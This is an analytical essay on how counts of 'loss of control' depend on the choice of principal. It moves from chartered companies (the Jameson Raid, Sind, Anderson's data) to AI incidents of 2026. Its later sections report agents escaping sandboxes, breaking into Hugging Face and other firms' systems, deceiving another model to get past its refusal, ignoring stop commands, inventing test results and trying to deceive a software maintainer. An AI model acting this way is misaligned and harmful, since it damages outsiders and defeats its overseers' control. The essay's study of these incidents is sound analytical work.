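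Rhodes therefore wanted the invasion, but not on that day. He lost control of the timing, which ruined everything else. He had made this easy by giving Jameson, an impatient man, the troops and an undated invitation. Someone who thinks Rhodes had in effect left the decision to Jameson would say that Rhodes kept control and regretted the result.

The London board had given Rhodes a power of attorney, which let him act in the company's name without consulting the board. A committee of the House of Commons found in 1897 that two directors besides Rhodes, Alfred Beit and Rochfort Maguire, had known of the plan for the raid. Later evidence suggests that a third, Albert Grey, knew as well. The dukes at the head of the board apparently did not. They had delegated the management of a colony and had not given permission to invade a neighbouring state, but they had left no instructions that would have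 stopped him. It is unclear whether the dukes lost control, or whether the shareholders did. The shareholders had no warning of the raid, but Rhodes left the board in 1896 and was back on it two years later, so any anger among them did not last.

#### What Chamberlain knew

Joseph Chamberlain became colonial secretary in June 1895. That autumn he transferred a strip of land along the Transvaal border to the company, officially to protect a railway it was building. Jameson's force gathered on that strip. Chamberlain certainly knew that people expected a rising in Johannesburg. On 18 December, when Britain was in a dispute with the United States over Venezuela, he wrote to an official that the rising should come at once or wait for at least a year or two.

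Historians dispute whether Chamberlain also knew what Jameson's men were for. Rhodes's agents in London claimed to have told him, and they described him as sympathetic in their telegrams to Cape Town. He said he had stopped anyone who began to tell him something he could not officially hear. He sat on the Commons committee that cleared him, and the committee let Rhodes's solicitor withhold some of the telegrams. Jean van der Poel, in *The Jameson Raid* (1951), concluded that Chamberlain was deeply involved, while his biographer J. L. Garvin defended him.

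When Chamberlain heard that Jameson had crossed the border, he disowned the raid, and the high commissioner in Cape Town ordered Jameson back. The order reached Jameson on the march and he ignored it. This does not prove that Chamberlain had lost control. He would have had reason to call Jameson back even if he had backed the plan, because Johannesburg had not risen and Britain now faced the blame for an unprovoked invasion.

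Whether the minister lost control depends on what he was told before December. If he gave the company the border strip knowing that it meant to invade in support of a rising, he left the preparations to his agents but kept control until Jameson moved too soon. If he thought that the police were there to guard a railway, or that they would move only on the high commissioner's orders, the company deceived him and he lost control. The surviving telegrams were written by men who wanted their partners to believe that the minister supported them, and he gave his own account when his career was at stake.

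| Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodes | He planned the invasion, but wanted Jameson to wait. | Lost control |
| London board | It gave Rhodes wide powers, and most directors did not know. | Unclear |
| Shareholders | They had no warning, and their wishes are hard to establish. | Unclear |
| Chamberlain | He expected a rising, and what he knew of the invasion is in dispute. | Unclear |

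### Phillips and Sharman on rulers' control

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman compare such companies, which they call "company-states", across three centuries. Seventeenth-century rulers chartered them to do what their own states were too weak to do overseas, and in return left them much independence. As European states grew stronger and came to regard war and government as public business, they brought the companies under control or replaced them. In the 1880s, governments revived the old method to get colonies cheaply. Phillips and Sharman judge the revival a failure because the new companies had less independence than the old ones, most made little money, and governments soon had to take over.

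This fits German East Africa well, and also the English company after 1773. It also supports the view that the early companies' rulers had granted them their independence. The States-General had chosen not to exercise control, so it did not lose control when Coen took Jakarta.

Comparing rulers with companies does less to explain the struggles inside a company. The Dutch directors could not stop their employees from smuggling, and Rhodes could not make his own administrator wait. The state was not the first to lose control in either case. The Jameson Raid also shows that closer supervision of a company does not always reach its men in the field. In 1895 the Colonial Office had a telegraph line to Cape Town and the power to revoke the company's charter. After the raid, it put the company's armed forces under a Crown officer but left the charter in place, and the company governed Southern Rhodesia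 until 1923.

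## How the number of escapes changes with the choice of principal

The best count of unauthorised conquests is in Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, which covers great powers rather than companies. Anderson found 258 acquisitions of territory by nine great powers between 1816 and 2014 and could classify 251 of them. In 55 of those, or 22 per cent, people on the periphery took the territory without authority from the capital. The other 196 were intentional.

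The count treats the leaders in the capital as the only principal. That suits a book about why states expand, but a chartered company also had directors, shareholders and governors. The number of escapes depends on which of these groups counts as the principal.

### Anderson's 251 acquisitions

An acquisition had to meet five conditions to enter the data. The great power had to use coercion, which excludes purchases such as Alaska. The land had to be foreign, and someone had to live there or claim it. The great power also had to succeed in taking the land and intend to keep it.

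Anderson then looked for the person who had ordered each acquisition. He called it intentional if a leader in the capital had ordered or authorised it beforehand. In wartime, an order from the military high command was enough. To call an acquisition inadvertent, he wanted one primary source or at least two secondary sources showing that no such leader had authorised it. All but three of the 55 cases meet that standard, according to his notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*.

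Anderson worked from existing datasets, encyclopedias, chronologies, detailed histories and some original documents, and often had trouble finding out who gave the order. Historians tend to explain why an empire wanted a territory and how it governed it, but say little about how the empire acquired it. Many write that "Russia" or "the British Empire" acquired a territory, without naming the person responsible. Leaders also had reason to conceal that they had not planned a conquest, so Anderson suspects that the true number is higher than 55.

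The seven cases he could not classify make little difference to the inadvertent share, which would be 21 per cent if all seven were intentional and 24 per cent if all were inadvertent. Anderson's earlier article, *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (2022), put the share at nearly 25 per cent.

Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 cases and France for 19. Russia has seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one. Almost half of the cases were in sub-Saharan Africa.

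#### The effect of the telegraph

If distance lets agents act on their own, the telegraph should make unauthorised conquest rarer. Anderson checked whether each territory had a telegraph station connected to the world network when the great power took it. Inadvertent acquisitions made up 10 of the 131 territories with a station (8 per cent) and 45 of the 120 without one (38 per cent).

Part of that gap could have other causes, because much else changed in the decades when the telegraph spread, and it reached nearby places first. Anderson therefore held constant the year, the distance from the capital, the geopolitical risk, whether a wider war was going on, and several features of the great power. The probability of inadvertent expansion was still 23 percentage points lower where there was a telegraph station. The standard error is about 7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be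 between 9 and 38 points.

Six of the ten exceptions were seizures of German colonies during the First World War, when commanders had unusual freedom. Conversely, leaders in the capital planned 75 acquisitions in places that had no telegraph. Slow messages made unauthorised conquest easier, but many governments still directed conquests by letter.

The telegraph result also applies only to the principal Anderson chose, because his measure is about how quickly a minister in the capital could reach the frontier. Lord Ellenborough, in India, was much closer to Sind than the cabinet was, so a cable to London would have mattered less to his control over Napier.

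#### The missing failures

Anderson warns above all that his data leave out failed attempts, which histories seldom record. Failed conquests that a government had ordered are also hard to tell apart from ordinary wars and raids. He thinks unauthorised ventures probably failed more often than planned ones, because they were worse prepared and the government at home could refuse to accept the result.

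The 22 per cent is therefore a share of successful acquisitions. It does not measure how often agents disobeyed, or how likely a disobedient agent was to succeed. Dan Altman and Melissa Lee have collected data that include failed attempts, though for a later period. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved armed forces acting without orders from their civilian superiors.

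### The chartered companies on Anderson's list

Half of Anderson's twenty British cases involved a chartered company or land that such a company had recently governed. Seven came from the East India Company's wars and treaties: the Maratha lands in 1818, Singapore, Upper Burma, Sind, Lower Burma and two parts of the Punjab. The others are North Borneo in 1888, Rhodesia in 1890 and Nigeria in 1900. All ten count as inadvertent because ministers in London had not authorised them. The classification of some would change if another party were treated as the principal.

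Singapore would still count as inadvertent if the directors were the principal, since they had given no order about it. With Lord Hastings as the principal, it is a borderline case, because he had authorised a post at the southern entrance to the straits on a condition that Raffles ignored. Anderson's two categories do not cover an agent who has permission but breaks its terms.

Whether the conquest of Sind counts as an escape from the governor-general, Ellenborough, depends on what he wanted. Beasley argues that he meant to use Napier to take the country and so remove a distribution point for opium from Malwa, in central India, and that Napier did not know this for a long time. If so, the conquest was not an escape. An older history, *Lord Ellenborough's Administration*, supports the opposite answer. Ellenborough had told Napier not to put the new treaties into effect until both sides had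 concluded and ratified them, but Napier seized the land within three days of presenting them to the amirs of Upper Sind. When Ellenborough learned that the treaties took too much land, he ordered a correction, but it reached the camp after the battle of Miani.

Historians also disagree about why Sind was annexed. *British Annexation of Sind in 1843* (2008) describes one school that blames Napier's hunger for glory and wealth, and another that attributes it to the search for a defensible frontier. Napier plainly broke an instruction about the treaties, but *kept control* still seems the better verdict for Ellenborough because he had left so much to Napier. Someone who gives more weight to the broken instruction would choose *bypassed*.

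Treating the companies' directors as the principal makes more difference in the later cases. Anderson dates North Borneo to May 1888, when Britain made it a protectorate. The founders of the British North Borneo Company had obtained grants from the sultans of Brunei and Sulu ten years earlier, and the company had governed the territory since receiving its charter in 1881. Its directors intended the acquisition. North Borneo is also one of the ten exceptions to the telegraph result. This is less surprising given that the company's head office was in London, because a cable to Borneo could help the directors supervise their men without helping ministers supervise the directors.

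The occupation of Rhodesia was also intentional for the company, since Rhodes planned the expedition. Ministers had granted the company a charter the year before, so one could argue that here too they had left the decision to the company. How Nigeria is classified depends on which act the entry for March 1900 describes. The directors of the Royal Niger Company had deliberately acquired territory by treaty in the 1880s. But the Crown took over that territory on 1 January 1900, and the directors had no authority over what British officials did there afterwards.

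If the directors were the principal, only two or three of these five cases would still be inadvertent, and Anderson's total would fall from 55 to 52 or 53, about 21 per cent of the 251 acquisitions. If the governor-general were the principal for Indian conquests, the total would fall to 51 or fewer, because governors-general themselves decided to annex the Maratha lands and both parts of the Punjab, and Ellenborough annexed Sind. The overall share hardly changes because most of the acquisitions had nothing to do with a company, but the share among company cases changes a great deal. Anderson's codebook gives a short narrative, reasons and sources for every acquisition, so someone could recode all the company cases in this way.

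### Ten episodes, judged for each principal

Anderson's list starts in 1816, after most of the conquests that made the English company famous, so the table below covers ten episodes from 1619 to 1896. "Superior abroad" means the person or council overseas who could give orders to the man who acted. "Home government" means the Crown, the ministers or, for the Dutch, the States-General. A dash means that the party did not exist, was itself the agent, or had no right to direct the act.

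| Episode | Superior abroad | Directors | Shareholders | Home government | Mughal emperor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War against the Mughals, 1686-90 | – | Kept | Unclear | Kept | – |
| Bengal, 1757 | Kept | Bypassed | Bypassed | Kept | Unclear |
| The diwani, 1765 | – | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Lost |
| Wellesley's Maratha war, 1803-05 | – | Lost | Unclear | Bypassed | – |
| Singapore, 1819 | Bypassed | Bypassed | Unclear | Bypassed | – |
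| Sind, 1843 | Kept | Lost | Unclear | Lost | – |
| Jakarta, 1619 | – | Bypassed | – | Kept | – |
| Dupleix's wars, 1749-54 | – | Bypassed | Unclear | Bypassed | – |
| German East Africa, 1884-85 | – | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| Jameson Raid, 1895-96 | Lost | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| **Total: lost control** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| **Total: lost control or bypassed** | **2** | **7** | **2** | **5** | **1** |
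| **Episodes with a verdict or "unclear"** | **4** | **10** | **9** | **10** | **2** |

These ten episodes illustrate disagreements between principals. Their totals show how much the number of escapes changes with the choice of principal. Because the episodes are not a random sample, the totals are not estimates of how often companies escaped.

In Bengal in 1757, the superior abroad was the council at Madras, whose instructions had suggested an alliance with the nawab's enemies. In the Jameson Raid, it was Rhodes. The proprietors voted against conquest in 1806, after the Maratha war, so their vote is weak evidence of what they had wanted in 1803.

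The shareholders' view of Sind is also unclear, though some objected loudly. *Speeches of Captain Eastwick on the Sinde Question* (Eastwick, 1862) reprints the request for a meeting that nine shareholders sent to the company's chairman in January 1844. In their first resolution, they called removing the amirs and seizing their country "uncalled for, impolitic, and unjust". Eastwick, who signed the request and had dealt with the amirs in person, told the General Court that annexation was a political and financial mistake. But nine signatures were the minimum for calling a meeting, and they do not show what the other shareholders wanted.

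German East Africa is the only episode on which the table differs from Anderson's list. He counts it as inadvertent, but in his notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* he describes it more as private citizens usurping the state's authority than as an agent escaping a principal. The government acquired the territory by issuing a charter. According to *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (2009), the Foreign Ministry drafted the charter under Bismarck's supervision. Bismarck had decided to accept Peters's claims nine days after learning of them.

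The society's investors also kept control, since the pressure to act came partly from them. By the autumn of 1884 the society had taken money from roughly 350 members, and the Foreign Office had turned down several of Peters's schemes. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the society's leaders feared an open revolt among the shareholders if they did not get an expedition under way.

#### How to read the totals

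On the strict count, the number of escapes ranges from none for the shareholders to two for the directors. If *bypassed* also counts as an escape, the directors' total rises to seven and the home government's to five. Anderson's category of inadvertent expansion covers both verdicts, so the looser count is the better comparison for his figure.

A writer who wants a dramatic number can count escapes from any principal instead of choosing one. In four of the ten episodes, at least one principal lost control: the emperor over the diwani, the directors over the Maratha war, the directors and the cabinet over Sind, and Rhodes over the Jameson Raid. In eight, an agent defied or bypassed at least one principal, but we cannot show that every principal lost control in any of those eight. The writer could truthfully say that the companies escaped "a master" in eight of the ten episodes, but this would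 mislead most readers.

The number of escapes is highest when the directors are counted as the principal, partly because they wrote so many orders. An agent can defy a principal only if the principal has given orders or made its wishes known. The Crown seldom lost control of the early companies, because it had granted them the right to make war and asked for little in return. A principal that gives up its authority in advance will have few escapes, so a low total is not necessarily a sign of good supervision.

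The directors' verdict on Sind depends on their still having some authority. Henry Tucker, a director, had warned in 1833 that they would become "a screen interposed between the Government and the British people" and take the blame for measures they had opposed. Joseph Hume quoted the warning in Parliament on 7 May 1844 (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*), when he asked for the letters about Ellenborough's recall. All 23 directors present had supported the recall; the twenty-fourth was ill. Hume believed that at least eighteen of the twenty-four supported the government, so party politics cannot easily explain the vote. The Duke of Wellington, a member of the cabinet, had publicly accused the directors of gross indiscretion.

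The recall shows that the directors still had some authority, but later in 1844 they acted as if they had accepted the annexation of Sind. A speaker in Hansard's *The Province of Scinde* said they had proposed that the governor-general send them a plan for its civil administration. That does not change the verdict for the directors to *bypassed*, because someone had to govern the province and they had no power to return it.

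### Other choices that change the total

#### Episodes, territories or companies

In the table, an episode is one war, grant or set of treaties, whatever its size. Singapore, a trading post on an island, counts as much as the diwani, which gave the company the revenue of three provinces. If each province counted separately, the directors' looser total would rise from seven out of ten to nine out of twelve, with no change in their control.

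Peters's expedition could be counted as ten acquisitions, four or one, because he made at least ten treaties in four regions and claimed about 140,000 square kilometres. Anderson's list has one entry for East Africa but separate entries for the Caroline, Mariana and Marshall Islands, all of which Japan took in October 1914.

Datasets divide up the same events differently. Correlates of War's *Territorial Change, 1816-2018 (v6)* (2019) records territorial changes that involved at least one recognised state, and lists who gained, who lost, the type of transfer and the date. Anderson could find only 205 of his 258 acquisitions in an earlier version. He attributes the difference partly to inclusion rules and partly to how cases were split or combined.

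Counting companies gives the lowest numbers. Six of the ten episodes belong to the English East India Company, so its history dominates the table. If each of the five companies is counted once, directors lost control of an acquisition in only one, the English company. Agents bypassed the directors or escaped their control in three: the English, Dutch and French companies. Counting episodes is better for finding how often a particular order failed, while counting companies is better for finding how many ever had a loss of control.

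The strictest rule about acquisitions would also drop the war of 1686 and the Jameson Raid, because neither won territory. They are in the table because they show who could direct a company's forces. Without them, the table has no cases of superiors abroad losing control. The directors' totals stay at two and seven, but out of eight episodes instead of ten.

#### Linked episodes

Many conquests led to others. The company is unlikely to have received the diwani without its victory in 1757. The directors had also kept the earlier gains, so Clive had reason to expect them to keep the later ones. The two episodes are therefore weaker evidence than two unrelated ones would be. If we count them as one, the looser count of escapes from the directors falls to six out of nine.

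Wellesley's case has the opposite problem, because the table includes only his Maratha war, though he also fought Mysore and took over the Carnatic and part of Oudh. Giving each of these four acts its own row would bring the table to thirteen episodes. Ministers had supported the Mysore war and the Carnatic takeover but were bypassed over Oudh, so the home government's looser total would rise from five out of ten to six out of thirteen. The directors' total would stay at seven, because their position on the three added acts is unclear.

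A principal's attitude can also change in the middle of a chain. In July 1885 Bismarck told Peters that his company should take "what it feels confident to take", and that they would see later what the government could support. Bismarck thus knowingly left the company to make any annexation it made on the strength of this message. Counting those annexations separately would add cases of *kept control* and make the German government look more in command than it had been when Peters first sailed.

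It is sensible to count two acts separately when the principal had a real chance to respond between them. The diwani should then have its own row, because the directors had eight years to change their orders. The Russian conquests of Chimkent and Tashkent, nine months apart and under the same general, are more doubtful, though Anderson lists them separately. Any rule has to apply to authorised conquests as well, because merging only the unauthorised ones would lower their share for no good reason.

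#### Unclear verdicts

On the strict count, the table shows no cases of shareholders losing control, but this is mostly because six of their nine entries are unclear. If all six were cases of lost control, the shareholders' strict total would rise from zero to six and their looser total from two to eight. The directors' totals are much less uncertain, at two or three on the strict count and seven or eight on the looser one.

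Leaving out the unclear cases hides this. It would give the directors a strict rate of two in nine, or 22 per cent, which happens to match Anderson's figure. The two figures are not comparable, because he counted something else over a different period and did not pick his cases to illustrate a point. It is better to give the range. It would also be a mistake to count shareholders' silence as consent, since they rarely had occasion to record what they thought of a distant war.

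#### Close calls

The totals are so small that one disputed verdict can change them as much as the choice of principal can. Sind is the home government's only case of lost control. If Peel could have given the province back, as the withdrawal from Afghanistan suggests, the home government's total is zero. It is also zero if "the home government" means Parliament rather than the cabinet, because the Commons refused to restore the amirs. If the directors no longer had any real authority over the frontier by 1843, their strict total falls from two to one.

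### How to report a count

An honest report names the principal, keeps the two kinds of escape apart, and says how the author chose the cases. It also gives the number of unclear verdicts and mentions the one most likely to change. For the directors, two or three sentences are enough:

The companies' directors lost control in two of ten episodes between 1619 and 1896, which were chosen to illustrate disagreements between principals. Agents bypassed the directors in five, the directors kept control in two, and one is unclear. Sind is the closest call and would not count if the directors no longer had authority over frontier policy.

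Anderson's result fits the same form:

Great powers acquired territory 251 times between 1816 and 2014, and leaders in the capital had not authorised 55 of these acquisitions beforehand. The count excludes failed attempts and does not distinguish leaders who could have returned the territory from those who could not.

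## Developers and users as the principals of an AI system

Anyone counting AI models that escaped control also has to name the principal whose control each model escaped, because several parties can give a model orders. The developer trains the model and sets its general rules. An operator, often another firm, builds a product on it and adds instructions. The user then gives it tasks. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they test their own models. When different parties fill these roles, a model may refuse one party because it is obeying another.

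### Whose control the definitions mean

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, names two principals. One of the dangers it covers is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Read literally, the "or" includes a model that evades its user's control while doing exactly what its developer wants. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it has no matching requirement for a model that deceives its users.

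The International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries write for governments, defines loss of control more strictly. Its 2025 edition describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with no clear path to regaining it. A model that defied its developer and obeyed a thief would not meet this definition, because the thief would be in control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not specify which humans.

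Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, surveyed the literature for a common definition of loss of control and did not find one. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement about how capable the system must be and whether people could regain control. The definitions it cites also differ on whose control counts. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal refers to "human designers or operators", so it does not cover a user whose orders a model ignores unless the user is also an operator. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, refers to human control in general, as does a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes human oversight failing. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, uses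 "anyone's control".

| Definition | Whose control | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's or the user's | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Designers' or operators' | No |
| EU code of practice | Humans', unspecified | No |
| RAND | Humans', unspecified | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Humans', unspecified | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Anyone's | Yes |
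| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Anyone's | No, but the risk must be catastrophic |

Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. This scale would stop people from using the same phrase for both a deleted file and human extinction. It does not distinguish cases by who was disobeyed, so a model that ignored its user and one that ignored its developer would rank equally if they did the same damage.

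### How developers rank the people who give orders

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It lists three kinds of principal (Anthropic, operators and users), and Claude should usually give their instructions weight in that order, though the order is not strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against them. Claude may refuse a request from Anthropic that is seriously wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle the matter. Just as the East India Company's chairman alone was not its Court of Directors, a single employee does not speak for Anthropic.

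OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, and then users'. "Developers" are the firms that build products on the model, called operators here. Text that a model finds on a web page or receives from another AI agent has no authority by default.

Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, and a customer asks it for help with a divorce. The chatbot obeys the bank, not the customer, when it refuses. If the customer asks how to make a nerve agent and the chatbot refuses, it obeys the developer. The customer hasn't lost control of the model in either case, because the customer's authority never extended that far. A clerk in Calcutta who refused a governor's order that the directors had forbidden would have been in a similar position.

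This lets developers decide what counts as disobedience to everyone else. If a developer's rules allowed its model to mislead users, the model would be obeying when it lied to them. That is a good reason to consider users separately. Someone who pays for a service has a claim to honest treatment under contract and consumer law, however the developer ranks them.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

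The best-known count of AI incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts that shared a conversation with an AI system as a screenshot or link. A post had to mention AI, use a word suggesting deception or surprise, and include an image or a chat link.

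The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then scored these out of 9 for evidence of "scheming" or related behaviour. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A score of 5 means that the post shows clear evidence and that a mundane explanation is less plausible, although the evidence may be partial or the act minor. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed experiments, the 895 posts that scored at least 5 yielded 698 incidents.

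Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint score was 0.77, so the model judged posts about as consistently as people did. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, and raising the threshold by one point would cut the total to 182.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period. Posts of any quality about scheming increased only 1.7 times, which suggests that publicity does not fully explain the rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave open whether models had become worse, people were using more agents, or users had become better at documenting what went wrong.

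The Observatory's later total is higher. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its August bulletin, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The two totals overlap for part of 2026, so they cannot be added together. The July figure caused alarm because it was almost double June's, but it was slightly lower than the 319 incidents of February and March. Unless the method had changed, July was a return to an earlier level.

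#### Users as the source of the evidence

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the principal in three ways. They define misalignment by the intentions or interests of "developers or deployers", their list of behaviours refers to "user intentions or company policy", and their examples refer to the deployer "and/or" the developer. An act against any of these parties can count as misalignment. The count of chartered companies that escaped "a master" used the same rule and came to eight out of ten.

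Most of the evidence is about users, because users wrote the posts. Reports of the July figures also referred to users. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described systems that "escaped user control" in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) referred to behaviour against users' intentions.

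The sample probably misses two kinds of case. A user who talks a model into breaking its developer's rules gets what he wanted, so he has little reason to complain in public. A user whose agent exceeded its permissions but finished the job may also be content, even though the agent *bypassed* him in the sense used for the companies. Anderson's list of conquests, by contrast, leaves out the failures.

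Two other counts show how much the number depends on the source. The AI evaluation organisation METR lists only 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which requires that an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Developers can search internal records that outsiders cannot, but unexpected behaviour is a much looser test than disobedience.

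#### What would remain if only the developer counted

Some of the Observatory's incidents would count as a loss of control whether the principal was the developer or the user. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a file to disk while in a read-only mode, and a Gemini agent in a planning mode started a second agent to make changes that it was not allowed to make itself. The developer had built these restrictions and the user had chosen them, so the agents acted against both.

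Other cases depend on how broadly one reads the developer's orders. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. No developer had mentioned those emails, but developers generally tell their models to follow users' legitimate instructions, so the agent also broke a standing order from its developer. An agent that invented test results "to sound authoritative" did so too, if its developer requires honesty. On this broad reading, most clear cases of disobedience to a user would also count as disobedience to the developer, but most would not if only the developer's specific limits counted.

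A few incidents concern developers more than users. In one, Claude asked Gemini to transcribe a video for a user, and Gemini refused. Claude then gave Gemini a false reason and got the transcription. The user received what they had asked for but did not learn of the deception. Gemini was presumably obeying Google when it refused, and Claude's deception got around that.

Refusals that follow the developer's rules and accidents should both disappear from a developer-only count. In one accident, Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and deleted a user's entire drive. The loss was serious, but the agent did not defy the developer or the user. To find a developer-only total, someone would have to go through the 698 incidents and record who had forbidden what.

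### The incidents of July and August 2026

Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 contain enough detail to answer the six questions about authority, wishes, orders, knowledge, reversal and acceptance. All three concern tests of models' ability to attack computer systems, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests. The organisations that were harmed had no authority over the models, so they were victims, not principals who had lost control.

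#### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models it was testing in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took some private data and credentials. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

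The agents were trying to pass a very hard test, and many were looking for answers outside it. OpenAI had not authorised this, and the agents' written reasoning shows that at least some of them recognised the problem. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and then another agent told it to go ahead. Under the Model Spec, a message from another agent has no authority by default, so that instruction did not excuse going ahead.

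How early OpenAI could have stopped the agents depends on who counts as "OpenAI". One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. They closed some of the routes and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had found others. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had announced an attack. OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the main model, but it could not undo the theft of data. It had *lost control* of what the agents did to outsiders, though it regained control of the agents within days of noticing the intrusion.

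Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, likewise describes the agents as having escaped the company's control. This claim differs from the Observatory's, although both are called "loss of control". The incident would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and used it.

#### Claude in three organisations' systems

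OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had ordered Claude to break into a machine in a fictional network and find hidden information, and had set no limits on where Claude could look. It had also told Claude that the setting was a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment.

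The three models behaved differently, so one verdict does not cover them all:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs the model came to recognise that the company's systems were real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. Early on, its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
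- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The research model had followed a mistaken instruction, and none of the three verdicts fits a principal that accidentally misdirects an obedient agent. Lord Ellenborough made a similar error when he confused two amirs in Sind. For Opus 4.7, *lost control* is the better verdict, because a simulation gives no permission to attack a real company and Anthropic could not undo the intrusion when it found out. But in two of the four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so someone who thinks it sincerely believed this would judge those runs "unclear". The evidence about what Mythos 5 knew conflicts throughout.

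Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its description of the prompt supports the conclusion for the research model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, stresses in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions in any of the summer's incidents. This is true, but it groups agents that defied their instructions with agents that followed wrong ones.

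#### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models developed by other organisations, so the user and the developers were separate in this case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

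The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told. As the user, it had relied on the developers' general rules. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, although agents misbehaved in other runs too.

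The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. The institute's staff ended every run within an hour of receiving an alert, and later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to clean up what the agents had left. The institute could therefore stop its agents and reverse most of what they had done. It is less certain whether the agents knowingly acted against the institute's wishes, because it has found mixed evidence on when they understood that the people were real.

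Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute turn off their misuse filters, but that did not permit the models to deceive strangers. If the agents knew they were dealing with real people, Mythos 5 broke Anthropic's rules on honesty, even though the institute had given no order about honesty. Mythos 5 would then have disobeyed Anthropic more clearly than it disobeyed the institute, and a count based on users' instructions would leave that out.

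| Incident | Principal | Where the principal stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI, as developer and user | It had tried to isolate the agents, and could not undo the theft. | Lost control |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, as developer and user | It had ordered a simulated attack, and the model continued against a real target. | Lost control |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, as developer and user | It had given false information, and what the model knew is in dispute. | Unclear |
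| Claude research model | Anthropic, as developer and user | It had misdirected a model that stopped on learning the truth. | None |
| AISI's tests | AISI, as user | It had allowed internet access and not forbidden deception, and it stopped the runs. | Unclear |
| AISI's tests | Anthropic and OpenAI, as developers | They had relaxed their filters but not their general rules. | Unclear |

*Bypassed* does not appear in this table, because no principal chose to keep what its agents had gained. The directors in London usually did.

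### Which part of the company an AI developer resembles

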